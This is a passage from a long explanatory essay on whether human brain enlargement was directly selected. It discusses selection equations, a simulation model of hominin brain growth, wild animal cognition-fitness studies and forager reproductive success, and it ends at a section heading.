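Here selection acts on trait *X*, and *Y* changes along with it. The intensity *i* is the selection differential on *X*, measured in standard deviations of *X*. The terms *h*ₓ and *h*ᵧ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and *σ*ᵧ is the standard deviation of *Y*. The genetic correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the genetic influences on the two traits vary together. Multiplying *i* by *h*ₓ gives the genetic change in *X*, multiplying that by *r* gives the resulting genetic change in *Y*, and multiplying by *h*ᵧ and *σ*ᵧ converts it into a measurable change in *Y*.

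Suppose, using invented numbers, that selection favours fertility with an intensity of 0.05, that heritability is 0.3 for fertility and 0.5 for brain size, and that the genetic correlation between the two traits is 0.3. Brain size would then increase by 0.05 × √0.3 × √0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.006 standard deviations, per generation. Over 1,000 generations, this adds up to nearly 6 standard deviations if nothing opposes it.

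That rate would be more than fast enough to triple brain size. If the standard deviation of brain size is about a tenth of the average, a tripling is roughly 11 standard deviations on a proportional scale. At this rate it would take about 1,900 generations, or 55,000 years at 29 years per generation, while the actual tripling took about 4 million years.

The difficulty is the condition that nothing opposes it. The geneticist Russell Lande's equation covers selection on several traits at once. For brain size (*b*) and fertility (*f*), it becomes

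change in brain size = *G*(*b*,*b*) × *β*(*b*) + *G*(*b*,*f*) × *β*(*f*)

*G*(*b*,*b*) is the genetic variance of brain size, *G*(*b*,*f*) is its genetic covariance with fertility, and each *β* is the strength of direct selection on that trait. A large brain needs a lot of energy, which could make *β*(*b*) negative. The brain would then grow only as long as selection on fertility increased brain size more than direct selection reduced it. Selection can also change the genetic correlation, so we can't assume it would stay at 0.3 for a thousand generations.

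Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, tested whether chance alone could explain the growth in brain size seen in the fossil record. They calculated how much brain size would be likely to change by chance over 74,000 generations. The observed growth was 3.4 standard deviations outside that expectation under one model and 2.1 under another, so selection was probably involved. Averaged over intervals of 40,000 generations, however, it needed to be only about a hundredth as strong as selection on fitness itself. The calculation can't show which trait was selected for, because selection on anything correlated with brain size would leave the same fossils. Roseman and Auerbach suspect that it wasn't brain size itself, but admit that this is only an intuition that nobody knows how to test.

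Body size is the most obvious trait that could have enlarged the brain as a side effect, since larger species generally have larger brains. Roseman and Auerbach reject this explanation, citing an analysis by the anthropologist Mark Grabowski which suggests that bodies grew because selection favoured larger brains. According to the University of Oxford's *Study shows brains grew faster as humans evolved*, brain size within individual species of human relatives also didn't consistently follow body size.

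Selection could also have acted on just one part of the brain. The neuroscientist Barbara Finlay and colleagues argued that mammal brains develop in such a fixed way that selection for one larger part tends to enlarge the rest. *The grammar of mammalian brain capacity* (2016) reports that one can calculate the size of almost every part quite accurately from the size of the whole brain, and that the cortex takes up a growing share as brains get larger. It suggests that human abilities came from adding more of the same computing units. If so, selection for sharper eyesight, for example, could have produced a cortex capable of much more than seeing.

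But parts of the brain may also grow together because they work together. A review of comparative studies excerpted by MindBlog (2022) supports this explanation over developmental constraint. In *Confounding explanations*, Dunbar accepts that constraints exist but denies they show that the brain grew first and gained its uses later. A rule about how brains grow doesn't explain why a particular lineage's brain grew, and selection for thinking could have worked through the same rule.

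### A model in which fertility enlarges the brain

The most detailed argument that the brain grew as a side effect is a mathematical model published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, simulates a population of females who reproduce without males, for simplicity. (Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees.) The model works as follows:

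1. Each female has an energy budget that rises with her body size.
2. She spends some of it on maintaining three kinds of tissue: her brain, her ovarian follicles (the sacs in which eggs mature) and the rest of her body. A kilogram of brain costs about ten times as much to maintain as a kilogram of ordinary tissue.
3. The rest of the energy goes into growth. Her genes control how she divides it among the three tissues at each age.
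4. Part of the brain's energy pays for learning and remembering skills, and a more skilled female obtains more energy from her surroundings.
5. Her fertility is proportional to the mass of her mature follicles. Her chance of surviving from one age to the next is constant, however large her brain is.
6. Mutations slightly change how she divides her energy, and they spread if they lead to more offspring.

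With the right settings, adult brains in the simulation evolve from about 0.6 kg to 1.3 kg, the size of a modern woman's, while bodies grow from about 30 kg to 50 kg. Without selection, none of a million random sets of genes produced a hominin-sized brain. Yet selection acts directly only on follicles, so *β*(*b*) in Lande's equation is zero and brain size changes only through its genetic link to follicles. Mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of follicles later in life. When González-Forero sets this link to zero at all ages, brain size doesn't evolve.

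The link has the right sign only if females have to get much of their energy by overcoming challenges alone, such as finding or processing difficult food. To produce human-sized brains, the model sets these ecological challenges at 60% of the total, cooperation with a peer at 30% and competition between groups at 10%. Cooperation makes brains smaller because individuals can rely on their partners' skills. Competition leads to arms races, but the resulting brains need too much energy to stay at human size.

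In most of the model's settings, each new skill adds less energy than the last, and for brains to reach human size, this decline must also be slow. González-Forero suggests that culture could slow it, because a skilled person can keep learning from what others have accumulated, but the model doesn't simulate culture. The outcome depends on ancestry too, since the brain can disappear altogether if the population starts with small bodies under the human settings.

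González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, compared the model with fossils of six hominin species. The results were mixed:

| Species | Decline in the benefits of learning | Age at which the simulated brain reaches adult size | Simulated growth over evolutionary time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | Slow | Over 12 years | Fairly close to the fossils |
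| Neanderthals | Slow | Over 12 years | Reaches full size too early |
| *H. heidelbergensis* | Slow | About 11 years | Reaches full size too early |
| *H. erectus* | Fast | 7–8 years | Levels off near 1,000 g too quickly |
| *H. ergaster* | Fast | 3–4 years | Swings between 750 g and over 1,000 g |
| *H. habilis* | Fast | 2–3 years | Swings between 400 g and nearly 1,000 g |

The final adult sizes match well for all six, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because González-Forero and Gómez-Robles chose three of the model's 26 parameters, the ones that set the mix of challenges, to best reproduce each species' adult brain and body size. With three parameters to adjust, matching two measurements isn't surprising. The paths are a better test, and they call the one for *H. ergaster* unrealistic.

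Brain and body size also jump at the start of the runs, as soon as González-Forero switches from the settings for early hominins to those for later ones and before any genes have evolved. By contrast, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that most of the growth in brain size in the fossil record took place within species. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles accept that conditions probably changed more gradually than in the model.

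The model's match with the timing of culture is more impressive. The model requires the benefits of learning to begin diminishing less steeply at some point after *H. erectus* and before *H. heidelbergensis*, and stone tools suggest that culture began to accumulate at about that time. The model also produces a long childhood and an adolescence, although it uses five other parameters set by hand to fit human growth.

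### Is the brain in the model really a by-product?

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe the simulated human brain as a spandrel, meaning that selection acts directly on follicles and the brain evolves as a by-product. The brain is still useful, since it stores the skills that bring in food. In their view, this refutes the common intuition that an organ so complex, and that uses so much energy, couldn't be a by-product. That intuition led most commentators to dismiss the same suggestion when Finlay made it.

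But they also acknowledge that this result is "necessarily the case" given their assumptions. If survival is constant and fertility depends directly only on follicles, only follicles can be under direct selection. By the same reasoning, eyes, hands and stomachs would be by-products too. The model therefore isn't evidence that the brain evolved without direct selection.

Whether the large human brain counts as a side effect depends partly on what "selection for" means. González-Forero distinguishes direct selection from total selection, which also includes a trait's effects on fitness through other traits. Early in the simulated history, total selection favoured larger brains at every age, and it became slightly negative only as brains approached human size. Sober's definition doesn't require a trait's effect on reproduction to be immediate. By that definition, there was selection for larger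 brains in the model for much of the time, because they brought in energy that females could turn into offspring. González-Forero still calls the brain a by-product because changing the challenges or the benefits of learning alters only how females develop, and never which trait selection directly favours. This describes the equations correctly, but the story behind them is close to the ecological account, in which cleverer animals got more food.

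The model is also consistent with the argument that a large brain must have had benefits that outweighed its costs. It includes a benefit, and the brain doesn't grow when that benefit is too small.

A true side effect would require a link between brain and fertility that didn't depend on the brain being useful, and nobody has shown that such a link existed. Leadbeater and Thornton note that González-Forero and Gómez-Robles can't yet explain why the two become so tightly linked even in the model. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite suggestive genetic findings, such as that many of the same genes are active in the brain and the testis, and that some mutations that affect male reproduction also cause unusually large heads. Leadbeater and Thornton add that in the worm *C. elegans*, changing one signalling pathway alters both learning and the timing of growth and reproduction. But a shared gene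 can improve one organ and harm another, and these findings don't establish that the same genes enlarge the brain and raise fertility in adulthood, as the model requires.

The assumption of constant survival may be wrong too. Song and van Schaik (2025), in *Slowly but Surely*, used long-term records of 18 wild primate species and found that young females were more likely to survive to the age of first reproduction in species with larger brains for their body size. A one standard deviation increase in relative brain size was associated with a 0.77 standard deviation increase in (transformed) survival, compared with 0.47 for body size. Song and van Schaik think that larger-brained parents protect and feed their young better. If so, selection could favour larger brains directly rather than through follicles. However, the sample is small, and slow-living species may have both larger brains and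 better infant survival for some other reason.

González-Forero says the model shows why the human brain could have evolved but hasn't established why it did. KLI, the Austrian institute where González-Forero works, adds that confirming the by-product claim would at least require comparing this model with ones in which selection favours cognition. That comparison is now practical because a run takes about four minutes, down from three days. So far, the model shows that brain growth doesn't require direct selection on intelligence, but it doesn't rule out that such selection occurred.

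### A side effect first and a target later

General intelligence could also have started as a side effect and become a target of selection once people had it. Something similar may have happened in birds. *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2026) cites a study by Fristoe and colleagues, which found that birds with relatively large brains cope better with variable environments but had usually evolved those brains before moving into them. In those cases, the benefit of coping with variable environments can't be what first enlarged their brains, but selection could have started to favour large brains for this use after the birds moved.

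In humans, the change could have reinforced itself. *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction* describes a loop in which a larger brain has tissue available for new abilities, people use those abilities to change their surroundings, and the new surroundings favour different brains. Pinker describes a similar process and compares it to the way beavers evolved to suit the ponds they had made. Know-how and language make each other more valuable, since people can share what they know by talking. Being slightly better at solving new problems might have brought hominins almost no benefit at first and a large benefit a million years later. The AI researcher Paul Christiano relies on a change of this kind in an argument about how fast AI will progress.

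The order of events fits the side-effect account reasonably well. Gripping hands and upright walking came before the brain expanded, so they can't have evolved for toolmaking. *H. erectus* already had a brain of about 1,000 g, more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, before there are clear signs of accumulating culture. Much of the growth therefore happened for reasons other than the benefits of a large stock of shared knowledge. But those reasons may have included solving everyday problems, in which case intelligence was a target from the start. Stone tools also reveal little about how people used wood and plants or dealt with each other.

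This mixed view is probably the most plausible account, though partly because it would fit almost any fossil sequence if the date of the change can move freely. Unlike the pure side-effect view, it predicts that at some stage individuals who were better at solving new problems left more offspring because of that ability. Nobody can check this in *H. erectus*, but researchers can look for the same effect in living animals.

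## Whether better problem-solvers leave more offspring in other animals

The most direct way to find out whether selection favours problem-solving is to test wild animals and then see whether those that score well live longer or raise more young. Biologists have done this since about 2009. These studies define "intelligence" as a score on tests of learning, memory, self-control or problem-solving, so they are evidence about general intelligence only to the extent that the tests measure it.

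Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness*, reviewed 45 of these studies, covering 26 species, mostly birds. They included only studies that tested animals first and recorded their fates afterwards. The studies examined 211 relationships between a test score and some measure of survival or reproduction, of which 149 (71%) were not statistically significant. Of the rest, better performers survived or reproduced more successfully in 48 cases and less successfully in 14.

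If no real links existed, about 5% of the 211 results, or 10 or 11, would be significant by chance, split evenly between positive and negative. To get 48 significant positive results by chance, researchers would have had to run about 1,900 tests and leave most of them unpublished. So some of the positive links are probably real.

But publication bias has probably inflated their share. A real effect is easier to detect in a larger sample, yet the larger studies were less likely to report a significant link. Also, 43 of the 62 significant links were restricted in some way, such as applying only to one sex or depending on body weight. Researchers who search their data for such links will find some by chance, and none of the 45 studies had registered its analysis in advance. Madden and colleagues add that the restrictions could be real, in which case selection acts on cognition only in some groups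 or conditions.

They had planned to pool effect sizes in a meta-analysis, but after reading the studies closely they doubted that the result would be robust. The measures of fitness ranged from days survived to the attractiveness of a male's traits, so an average would have been hard to interpret. They counted significant and non-significant results instead. This method gives a null result from a small study as much weight as one from a large study, and it doesn't show how strong the links are. The 71% is therefore not an estimate of how often cognition makes no difference.

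Madden and colleagues also modelled how likely a test was to report a significant link, allowing for sample size and other differences between studies. The probability was 43% for tests of survival (plausible range 18% to 73%) and 9% for tests of reproduction (2% to 25%). One likely reason for the difference is that nobody had measured reproduction over a whole lifetime. The best studies counted the young that reached independence in a single year, which is a poor guide to the lifetime total of an animal that breeds for many years. Survival also depends on many things that cognition could improve, such as finding food and noticing predators.

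Links were also clearly more likely for what Madden and colleagues call broad abilities, such as problem-solving and innovation, than for specific ones, such as memory for places. The probability of a significant link was 34% for broad abilities and about 9% for specific ones. (The paper prints 0.91 for specific abilities, evidently a slip for 0.091, since the range given is 0.02 to 0.25.) The review's abstract describes links as more likely for "general" than for specific abilities, but only 17 relationships involved a general score that combined several tests, too few to tell whether such scores differ from the rest.

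Madden and colleagues suggest either that a problem-solving task draws on many specific abilities, any of which might affect fitness, or that selection acts on the whole behaviour and not on its components. Another explanation is that problem-solving tasks also measure things other than cognition, a point Sol and colleagues make about such tasks in general. A hungry or persistent animal may solve more puzzles, and persistence could help it survive whether or not it is clever.

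### Great tits

Cole, Morand-Ferron and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive ability influences reproductive life history variation in the wild*, briefly took 468 wild great tits into captivity, gave them a new problem to solve, and followed their breeding after release. Females that solved the problem laid larger clutches. They also foraged over smaller areas and had shorter working days, which suggests they used their surroundings more efficiently. They didn't live in better habitats or breed at better times. But they deserted their nests more often, which left little or no overall selection on problem-solving.

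According to *An Experimental Test of a Causal Link* (2017), the desertions followed disturbance by people. If solvers are warier of people, they might desert much less often in a wood without researchers, and selection there might favour them.

The 2013 paper *Problem-solving performance is correlated with reproductive success* describes a test in which great tit parents had to pull a string to remove an obstacle and enter their nest box. Nests with at least one parent that solved the task lost fewer chicks before fledging, and faster solvers had larger clutches and more fledglings. But the causation could be reversed, because parents with more chicks to feed may try harder to get in.

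The 2017 experiment tested this on the Swedish island of Gotland by moving chicks between 150 nests. The researchers added two chicks to 57 broods, removed two from 54, and swapped chicks in the other 39 without changing the number. They then blocked each nest box with a door that opened when a bird pulled a string with its feet. About 41% of females and 23% of males solved the problem, and parents with extra chicks were no more likely to solve it than the others. In 2012, but not in 2013, pairs in which both parents solved it fledged more young than other pairs, regardless of whether their brood had been enlarged, reduced or kept the same size. Pairs with at least one solver brought food to the nest more often in both years.

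The experiment makes it unlikely that large broods cause problem-solving, but it doesn't show that problem-solving causes large broods. To show that, the researchers would have had to change the birds' problem-solving without changing anything else. Good health, for example, might lead a parent both to feed its chicks more often and to persist longer at a closed door. Healy (2025), in *Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition*, points out that body size and condition contribute most to reproductive success, which makes any contribution from cognition hard to detect.

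### General scores and separate skills

If selection favours general intelligence, a score that combines several tests should predict fitness at least as well as the individual tests do. Researchers have examined this in four species and found a different result in each.

The best evidence for a general ability comes from the Australian magpie. Ashton, Ridley and colleagues tested wild magpies on self-control, colour learning, reversal of that learning, and memory for places (*Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness*, 2018). They found that birds that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and that females with better scores did better on three measures of reproductive success.

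It is less clear whether the common factor is intelligence. Smulders (2018), in *Smarter through group living*, asks whether the factor behind all four tests is cognitive or motivational, and notes that the study tested 56 birds from 14 groups. All the tests rewarded success with food, so a bird keener on food might do better on each of them and also bring more to its chicks. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* reports that food intake, body size, fear of new objects and time spent on the task did not explain why magpies from larger groups scored higher. This makes a purely motivational explanation less likely, but it concerns the link between scores and group size, not the link between scores and reproduction.

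Even if the magpies' scores measure intelligence, that intelligence may not be able to evolve much. Sol and colleagues cite work that found no significant heritable variation in learning among magpies. According to the breeder's equation, a trait with zero heritability won't change however many extra young the best performers raise. The correlation between scores and group size appears early in life, so living in a large group may train young magpies to do well on the tests.

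Southern pied babblers, birds that breed in cooperative groups in the Kalahari, show the opposite link between test performance and reproduction. In 38 wild birds, a single factor explained 59.5% of the variation across tests of learning, reversal learning and self-control. Dominant pairs produce nearly all the young, and among 19 dominant birds the better performers had fewer fledglings per year. Age may explain part of this, because older females had lower scores and tended to produce more fledglings. The scores also didn't predict how many fledglings survived to independence, which depended mainly on drought. So the babblers are only weak evidence that selection acts against a general ability.

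In *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate* (2023), Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler studied grey mouse lemurs, small nocturnal primates from Madagascar. They tested 198 lemurs on problem-solving, spatial memory, self-control and understanding of cause and effect, and had enough data on 147 of them to analyse survival. Doing well on one test didn't predict doing well on the others, so there was no general factor. Lemurs with a better average across the tests lived longer, but no single test score had a statistically significant effect.

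More exploratory lemurs did worse on the tests but lived longer, once the analysis allowed for the other traits. Fichtel and colleagues suggest that some lemurs gather information carefully while others act fast and accept more mistakes, and that the two strategies work about equally well. If so, selection could maintain both without making lemurs cleverer over time. The study recorded survival, not offspring, and didn't establish whether the differences in performance were heritable.

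In African striped mice, performance on particular tests predicted survival, but a combined score didn't. Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, tested 143 mice in a South African semi-desert and recorded which ones survived the dry season. Mice that quickly learned to leave a box through a swinging door lived longer, as did mice that were better at going round a transparent barrier to reach food. But mice that opened more lids to get food died sooner, even though the door and lid tests were both meant to measure problem-solving.

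These links are fragile. Only 13 of the 135 mice failed to open the door at the first attempt, so the door result depends on very few animals, and the survival analysis for the barrier task included just 31. Rochais and colleagues report 24 relationships between performance and survival, counting interactions with sex, age and weight. Four were significant, with *p*-values between 0.033 and 0.045, though chance alone would produce about one. They think the door and barrier tests resembled real life more closely than the lids did, since mice often have to get back to the nest or take an indirect route. They suspect the lids partly measured appetite or willingness to take risks.

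### Slow pheasants and forgetful chickadees

Faster learners can also die sooner. Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *The quick are the dead*, raised pheasants from hatching, so all the birds had similar experience before testing. The chicks learned which places or colours hid a mealworm, and the researchers then switched the rule. At ten weeks they released the birds on a farm in Devon. After 60 days, 76 of the 154 birds in the analysis were alive. The survivors had been about 30% slower to learn the new rule than the birds that died.

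This was surprising because biologists often use reversal learning as a measure of flexibility. Flexibility may have been a disadvantage on this farm, which had feeders full of grain in fixed places. A pheasant could do well by sticking to one feeder, while a bird that kept trying alternatives might meet more foxes. However, exploratory behaviour in early tests didn't predict survival, and fast reversers didn't visit more feeders. Sol and colleagues suggest instead that birds which form strong first associations survive better but find those associations harder to undo. That doesn't fit well either, since pheasants that learned the first rule quickly were, if anything, slightly quicker to reverse it. The effect was about the same size in both years but statistically significant only in the first.

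Heavy birds that learned the original rule quickly were more likely to survive, while light birds that learned it quickly were less likely to. If this result is real, the value of learning depends on the animal's other traits. For example, a large pheasant might be able to defend a food source it discovers, while a small one might be chased off.

The clearest evidence that selection favours a mental ability comes from mountain chickadees, which hide tens of thousands of food items each autumn and need them to survive the winter. For *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees* (2024), Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues put up sets of eight feeders that read a tag on each bird's leg. Only one feeder in each set opened for each bird, and the researchers counted how many wrong feeders the bird tried first. They tracked 227 chickadees, some for several years.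 Their model predicts an average life of 3.1 years for birds with the best spatial memory and 1.2 years for those with the worst.

Chickadees breed once a year and lay about seven eggs, so two extra years could mean 14 more offspring. Welklin and colleagues calculated that figure from clutch size and didn't count the young. Still, spatial memory is highly heritable in this population, and it should matter because the birds use it to find food they have stored. Better performers didn't get more food from the test, because every bird eventually found its feeder, and good and bad performers made about as many visits. The link between memory and lifespan also remained when the researchers left out birds that died in their first winter.

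In the same population, however, reversal learning had no significant link with life span, and memory for places didn't predict reversal learning. The chickadees therefore show selection for a narrow skill that solves a recurring problem, as one would expect if most mental abilities evolved for particular jobs.

Even this kind of skill may evolve differently in another food-storing species. *The heritability of spatial memory and caching behaviour in a food-storing bird* contrasts the chickadee with the toutouwai, a New Zealand robin whose spatial memory seems to be much less heritable. Toutouwai store insects and other invertebrates for hours or days in a mild climate. Forgetting a store may do them little harm because other food is available, so selection on memory may be weaker.

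### Breeding animals for learning and for large brains

In the wild, many things differ between good and bad performers. Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing the parents themselves. They breed from the best learners in each generation, or from the animals with the largest brains, and then compare the descendants with those of other lines. In their discussion of the pheasants, Madden and colleagues summarise several such experiments:

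| Animal | Bred for | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | Faster learning | Shorter life; larvae competed less well |
| Fruit fly | Better long-term memory | Less resistance to drying out |
| The worm *Caenorhabditis remanei* | Better learning about smells | Males less active and less likely to survive, but with more offspring |
| Guppy | Larger brain | Females better at a number task; fewer offspring, but better survival with predators |

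In each case the ability or the brain changed under selection, so it must have been partly heritable. Yet the animals had not already evolved to learn as fast or have brains as large as their genes allowed. The drawbacks of these traits may explain why. If faster learning shortens a fly's life, natural selection will stop favouring it once the loss outweighs the gain.

The disadvantages may not come from thinking itself. Genes that improve learning may harm the larvae by some other route, and small captive populations can accumulate harmful genes by chance. Laboratory animals also have plenty of food and often no predators, so a large brain has fewer chances to be useful. Guppies with larger brains had fewer offspring but survived better when the tank contained predators, so an experiment without predators would have found only the drop in offspring.

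These trade-offs also complicate field studies, most of which measure only one part of fitness. According to Sol and colleagues, the length of a female baboon's reproductive life accounts for about half of the variation in lifetime fitness, so a small loss of years could easily outweigh a gain in yearly births. They also describe male New Zealand robins with good spatial memory that raised more young per nesting attempt but no more over the whole season.

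### What a null result can show

Most of the 149 non-significant results did not come from large, precise studies, so they are not good evidence that selection on cognition is now weak or absent in those populations. Sol and colleagues note that studies in this field usually last two or three years and often include few animals.

The tests are also noisy. *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* puts the repeatability of pheasants' scores across variants of the same task at 0.04 to 0.26, where 1 would mean that the birds' scores never changed relative to one another. If an ability affects survival but a test measures it with a repeatability of 0.04, the observed correlation between score and survival is only √0.04, or a fifth, of the true one. Researchers would need 25 times as many pheasants to detect it as they would with a perfect test. At a repeatability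 of 0.26, they would need about four times as many.

A precise study could also find no effect even though the ability is vital. Every pheasant needs a working heart, but if all their hearts work well, heart function won't explain which pheasants die. Similarly, a species may be clever enough for every problem it regularly meets, so small differences between individuals stop mattering. Past selection could have produced this situation. Selection would then act mainly against animals at either extreme, and a small sample would include few of them.

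In social species, the benefit of intelligence may go to the whole group. If one monkey finds a way to open a new kind of fruit and the others copy it, they all eat better. The inventor gains little relative to its neighbours, and selection within the group acts on relative fitness. Comparing individuals would then miss a benefit that the group depends on.

So a null result puts an upper limit on how strong selection on a particular test score could be in one population over a few years. It doesn't show that the ability is useless or that selection never favoured it.

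### How weak the selection could have been

The breeder's equation roughly shows how little selection would have been enough in human ancestors. The calculation requires a trait whose total change is known, so the example uses brain size.

Suppose that hominin brains tripled over about 120,000 generations, or between three and four million years. With a standard deviation of 10% of the average, as before, the tripling amounts to about 11 standard deviations (ln 3 ÷ 0.1). Spread evenly, that is 11 ÷ 120,000, or roughly 0.00009 standard deviations per generation. With a heritability of 0.5, the selection differential needed is

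*S* = *R* ÷ *h*² = 0.00009 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.0002 standard deviations

If brains average 1,000 g, with a standard deviation of 100 g, this means the average parent, weighted by number of offspring, had a brain only 0.02 g heavier than the population average.

Detecting such a small difference would take an enormous study. If the number of offspring varies so much that its standard deviation equals its average, the standard error of the estimated differential is about 1 ÷ √*n* for *n* individuals. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true differential must be about 2.8 times the standard error. Therefore

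*n* = (2.8 ÷ 0.0002)² ≈ 200 million

That is hundreds of times the number of chimpanzees alive today. A study of 468 animals, the number Cole and colleagues tested, would estimate the differential to within about 0.09 standard deviations, so it could easily miss selection strong enough to triple brain size in 250 generations. Field studies can detect strong selection, but they can't rule out the weak, steady selection that would have been enough in hominins.

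Selection needn't have been steady, however. The average of 0.0002 would be the same if selection had been 500 times stronger, at 0.1 standard deviations, in one generation out of every 500 and absent in the rest. A severe drought or a new predator might cause such an episode. Researchers could detect selection that strong with about 800 individuals, but only if they studied the right generation. The same average could also result from long periods in which selection favoured smaller brains, followed by stronger selection for larger ones.

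Chance also changes the average of a trait, because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. In a breeding population of 10,000, with the same heritability, this drift would typically shift average brain size by √(0.5 ÷ 10,000), or 0.007 standard deviations, in one generation, which is more than 70 times the change due to selection. But drift raises the average in some generations and lowers it in others, so over 120,000 generations it would typically add up to only about 2.4 standard deviations, compared with 11 for steady selection.

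On these assumptions, drift alone is unlikely to explain the growth of the human brain, which agrees with Roseman and Auerbach's analysis of the fossils. With a breeding population of 1,000, though, the typical drift would be nearly 8 standard deviations, and a tripling by chance would no longer be far-fetched. Drift would also have been as likely to shrink the brain as to enlarge it.

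## Whether intelligence has raised reproductive success in humans

Human ancestors hunted and gathered for nearly all of the period in which their brains evolved to be larger, so the closest living evidence comes from people who still do so or did until recently. Their lives differ from those of Stone Age people, and many trade with farmers. But most use little or no contraception and lose far more children than people in rich countries do, so a useful ability has more chance to affect how many descendants someone leaves.

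### Hunters and their children

In nonindustrial societies, anthropologists usually measure hunting skill, knowledge or social status, all of which depend only partly on intelligence. Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, pooled 288 results from 46 studies of foragers, herders and farmers. The studies measured men's status by strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, and reproductive success by such things as numbers of wives, births and surviving children. The average correlation between the two was 0.19 (0.18 among foragers), so status accounted for less than 4% of the variation in reproductive success.

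Hunting skill predicted reproductive success about as well as strength or wealth did. A man's status was more strongly associated with how many children he fathered than with how many of them died. This suggests that high-status men gained mainly by marrying earlier or more often, and less by feeding their families better. However, disease kills many children no matter how much food their father provides.

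The studies of hunting disagree with each other. Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues (2018), in *Foraging Performance, Prosociality, and Kin Presence Do Not Predict Lifetime Reproductive Success*, list the earlier ones alongside their own study of the Batek, who live in the rainforest of Peninsular Malaysia:

| People | Measure of hunting | Sample | Significant link with reproduction? |
|---|---|---|---|
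| Ache, living in the forest | Rank and measured catch | 176 | Yes |
| Ache, living on reservations | Measured catch | 157 | No |
| Dolgan and Nganasan | Skill rating | 142 | Yes |
| Hadza (three studies) | Rank or reputation | 39, 54 and 55 | Yes |
| !Kung | Good or bad hunter | 26 | No |
| Lamalera | Whale hunter or not | 364 | Yes |
| Meriam | Turtle hunter or not | 98 | Yes |
| Tsimane, more contact with outsiders | Rank | 59 | Yes |
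| Tsimane, remote villages | Measured catch | 57 | No |
| Kubo | Measured catch, or "show-off" or not | 12 | No |
| Batek | Measured catch | 25 | No |

Studies that ranked men by their reputation as hunters mostly found a link between hunting skill and reproductive success, while those that relied on the measured catch didn't. One possible reason is that a hunter's catch depends heavily on luck. Kim Hill and Keith Kintigh calculated that researchers would have to record an Ache hunter's catch on 260 days to estimate his average to within 20%. His neighbours have watched him for years, so his reputation may be the better measure of his skill.

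But reputation may reflect more than skill. Stibbard-Hawkes, Attenborough and Marlowe (2018), in *A Noisy Signal*, tested 72 Hadza hunters in Tanzania on archery, bow-pulling strength, eyesight and the ability to identify 21 recorded animal calls. They then asked other Hadza to rank photographs of the hunters they knew. Men who recognised more calls, were stronger or had better aim at ten metres had better reputations. Together with age, these three abilities explained 44% of the variation in reputation. When the researchers left out the men with the best and worst reputations, only strength remained significant.

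Knowing animal calls takes learning and memory, so this is some evidence that mental ability contributes to a hunter's reputation. In *Hadza Men With Lower Voice Pitch Have a Better Hunting Reputation*, Smith, Olkhov and colleagues found that reputation still predicted reproductive success after they controlled for voice pitch. But the researchers in these two studies did not check whether the men who knew more calls had more children.

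The Batek study has the best record of reproduction but a small sample. Two anthropologists, Kirk and Karen Endicott, weighed the food that 25 men and 19 women brought back to camp over 93 days in 1975 and 1976. The researchers then followed the families' genealogies until 2016, by which time everyone had finished having children. They had between 0 and 17 children each. Among both men and women, those who brought back more food per trip had no more surviving children than the others. Kraft and colleagues say theirs was the first study to test this in women, although women supply much of the food in foraging societies.

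A sample of 25 could have detected only a very strong link. Kraft and colleagues calculate that a study would need about 200 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of the usual size. But several of their estimates for hunting were negative, so a larger sample might not have found a benefit.

Batek customs may also remove the advantage of being a good forager. People share food widely, and a hunter who returns with game usually has someone else butcher and distribute it. Boasting is so unwelcome that men who had hunted together were reluctant to tell the Endicotts who had made the kill. About 18% of Batek children died before age 15, compared with 40% to 50% in most foraging societies, so good foragers had less opportunity to gain an advantage by keeping more of their children alive. If ancestral groups shared food like this, a clever forager's children would have eaten little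 better than the neighbours', so selection within the group would have been weak.

### Prestige and knowledge among the Tsimane

The Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, who farm as well as hunt, provide evidence about a wider range of abilities. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that men with more prestige had more children within marriage and that fewer of their children died. A man can earn prestige by speaking well, leading, hunting, or learning to deal with markets and town life. Dealing with towns is a new problem for the Tsimane, so the ability to do it is closer to general intelligence than skill at archery is. But men who could win fights also had more children within marriage, so the Tsimane results don't isolate the effect of intelligence either.

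*Traditional lifestyles, transition, and implications for healthy aging* reports that Tsimane mothers who know and use more plants have healthier children. The links between plant knowledge and health are positive but small, according to *An empirical comparison of knowledge and skill*, which mentions one study that found no link with height. These studies measured children's health but not their survival. A prosperous upbringing might also lead a mother both to know more plants and to feed her children better, without one causing the other.

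The correlations between status and reproductive success in foragers would imply very fast evolution if they reflected steady selection on an inherited trait. Suppose status correlates at 0.18 with the number of surviving children, and the standard deviation in the number of children is half the average. The selection differential on status is then 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09 standard deviations per generation. With a heritability of 0.5, the traits that give men status would change by 0.045 standard deviations per generation, or 11 standard deviations in about 7,000 years. Nothing in the fossil record changed that fast for long. Either much of the association must come from factors that aren't genetically inherited, such as good health in childhood, or the same traits must have had disadvantages elsewhere. Von Rueden and Jaeggi add that mutation and the reshuffling of genes in each generation can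 break up the combinations that made a man successful.

By contrast, the growth of the human brain required an average differential of only about 0.0002. If status causes men to have more children, and larger brains help men gain status, a correlation of 0.002 between brain size and status would produce that differential, before subtracting the disadvantages of a larger brain. A correlation that small is far too weak for a study of a few hundred foragers to detect.

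### What a polygenic score measures

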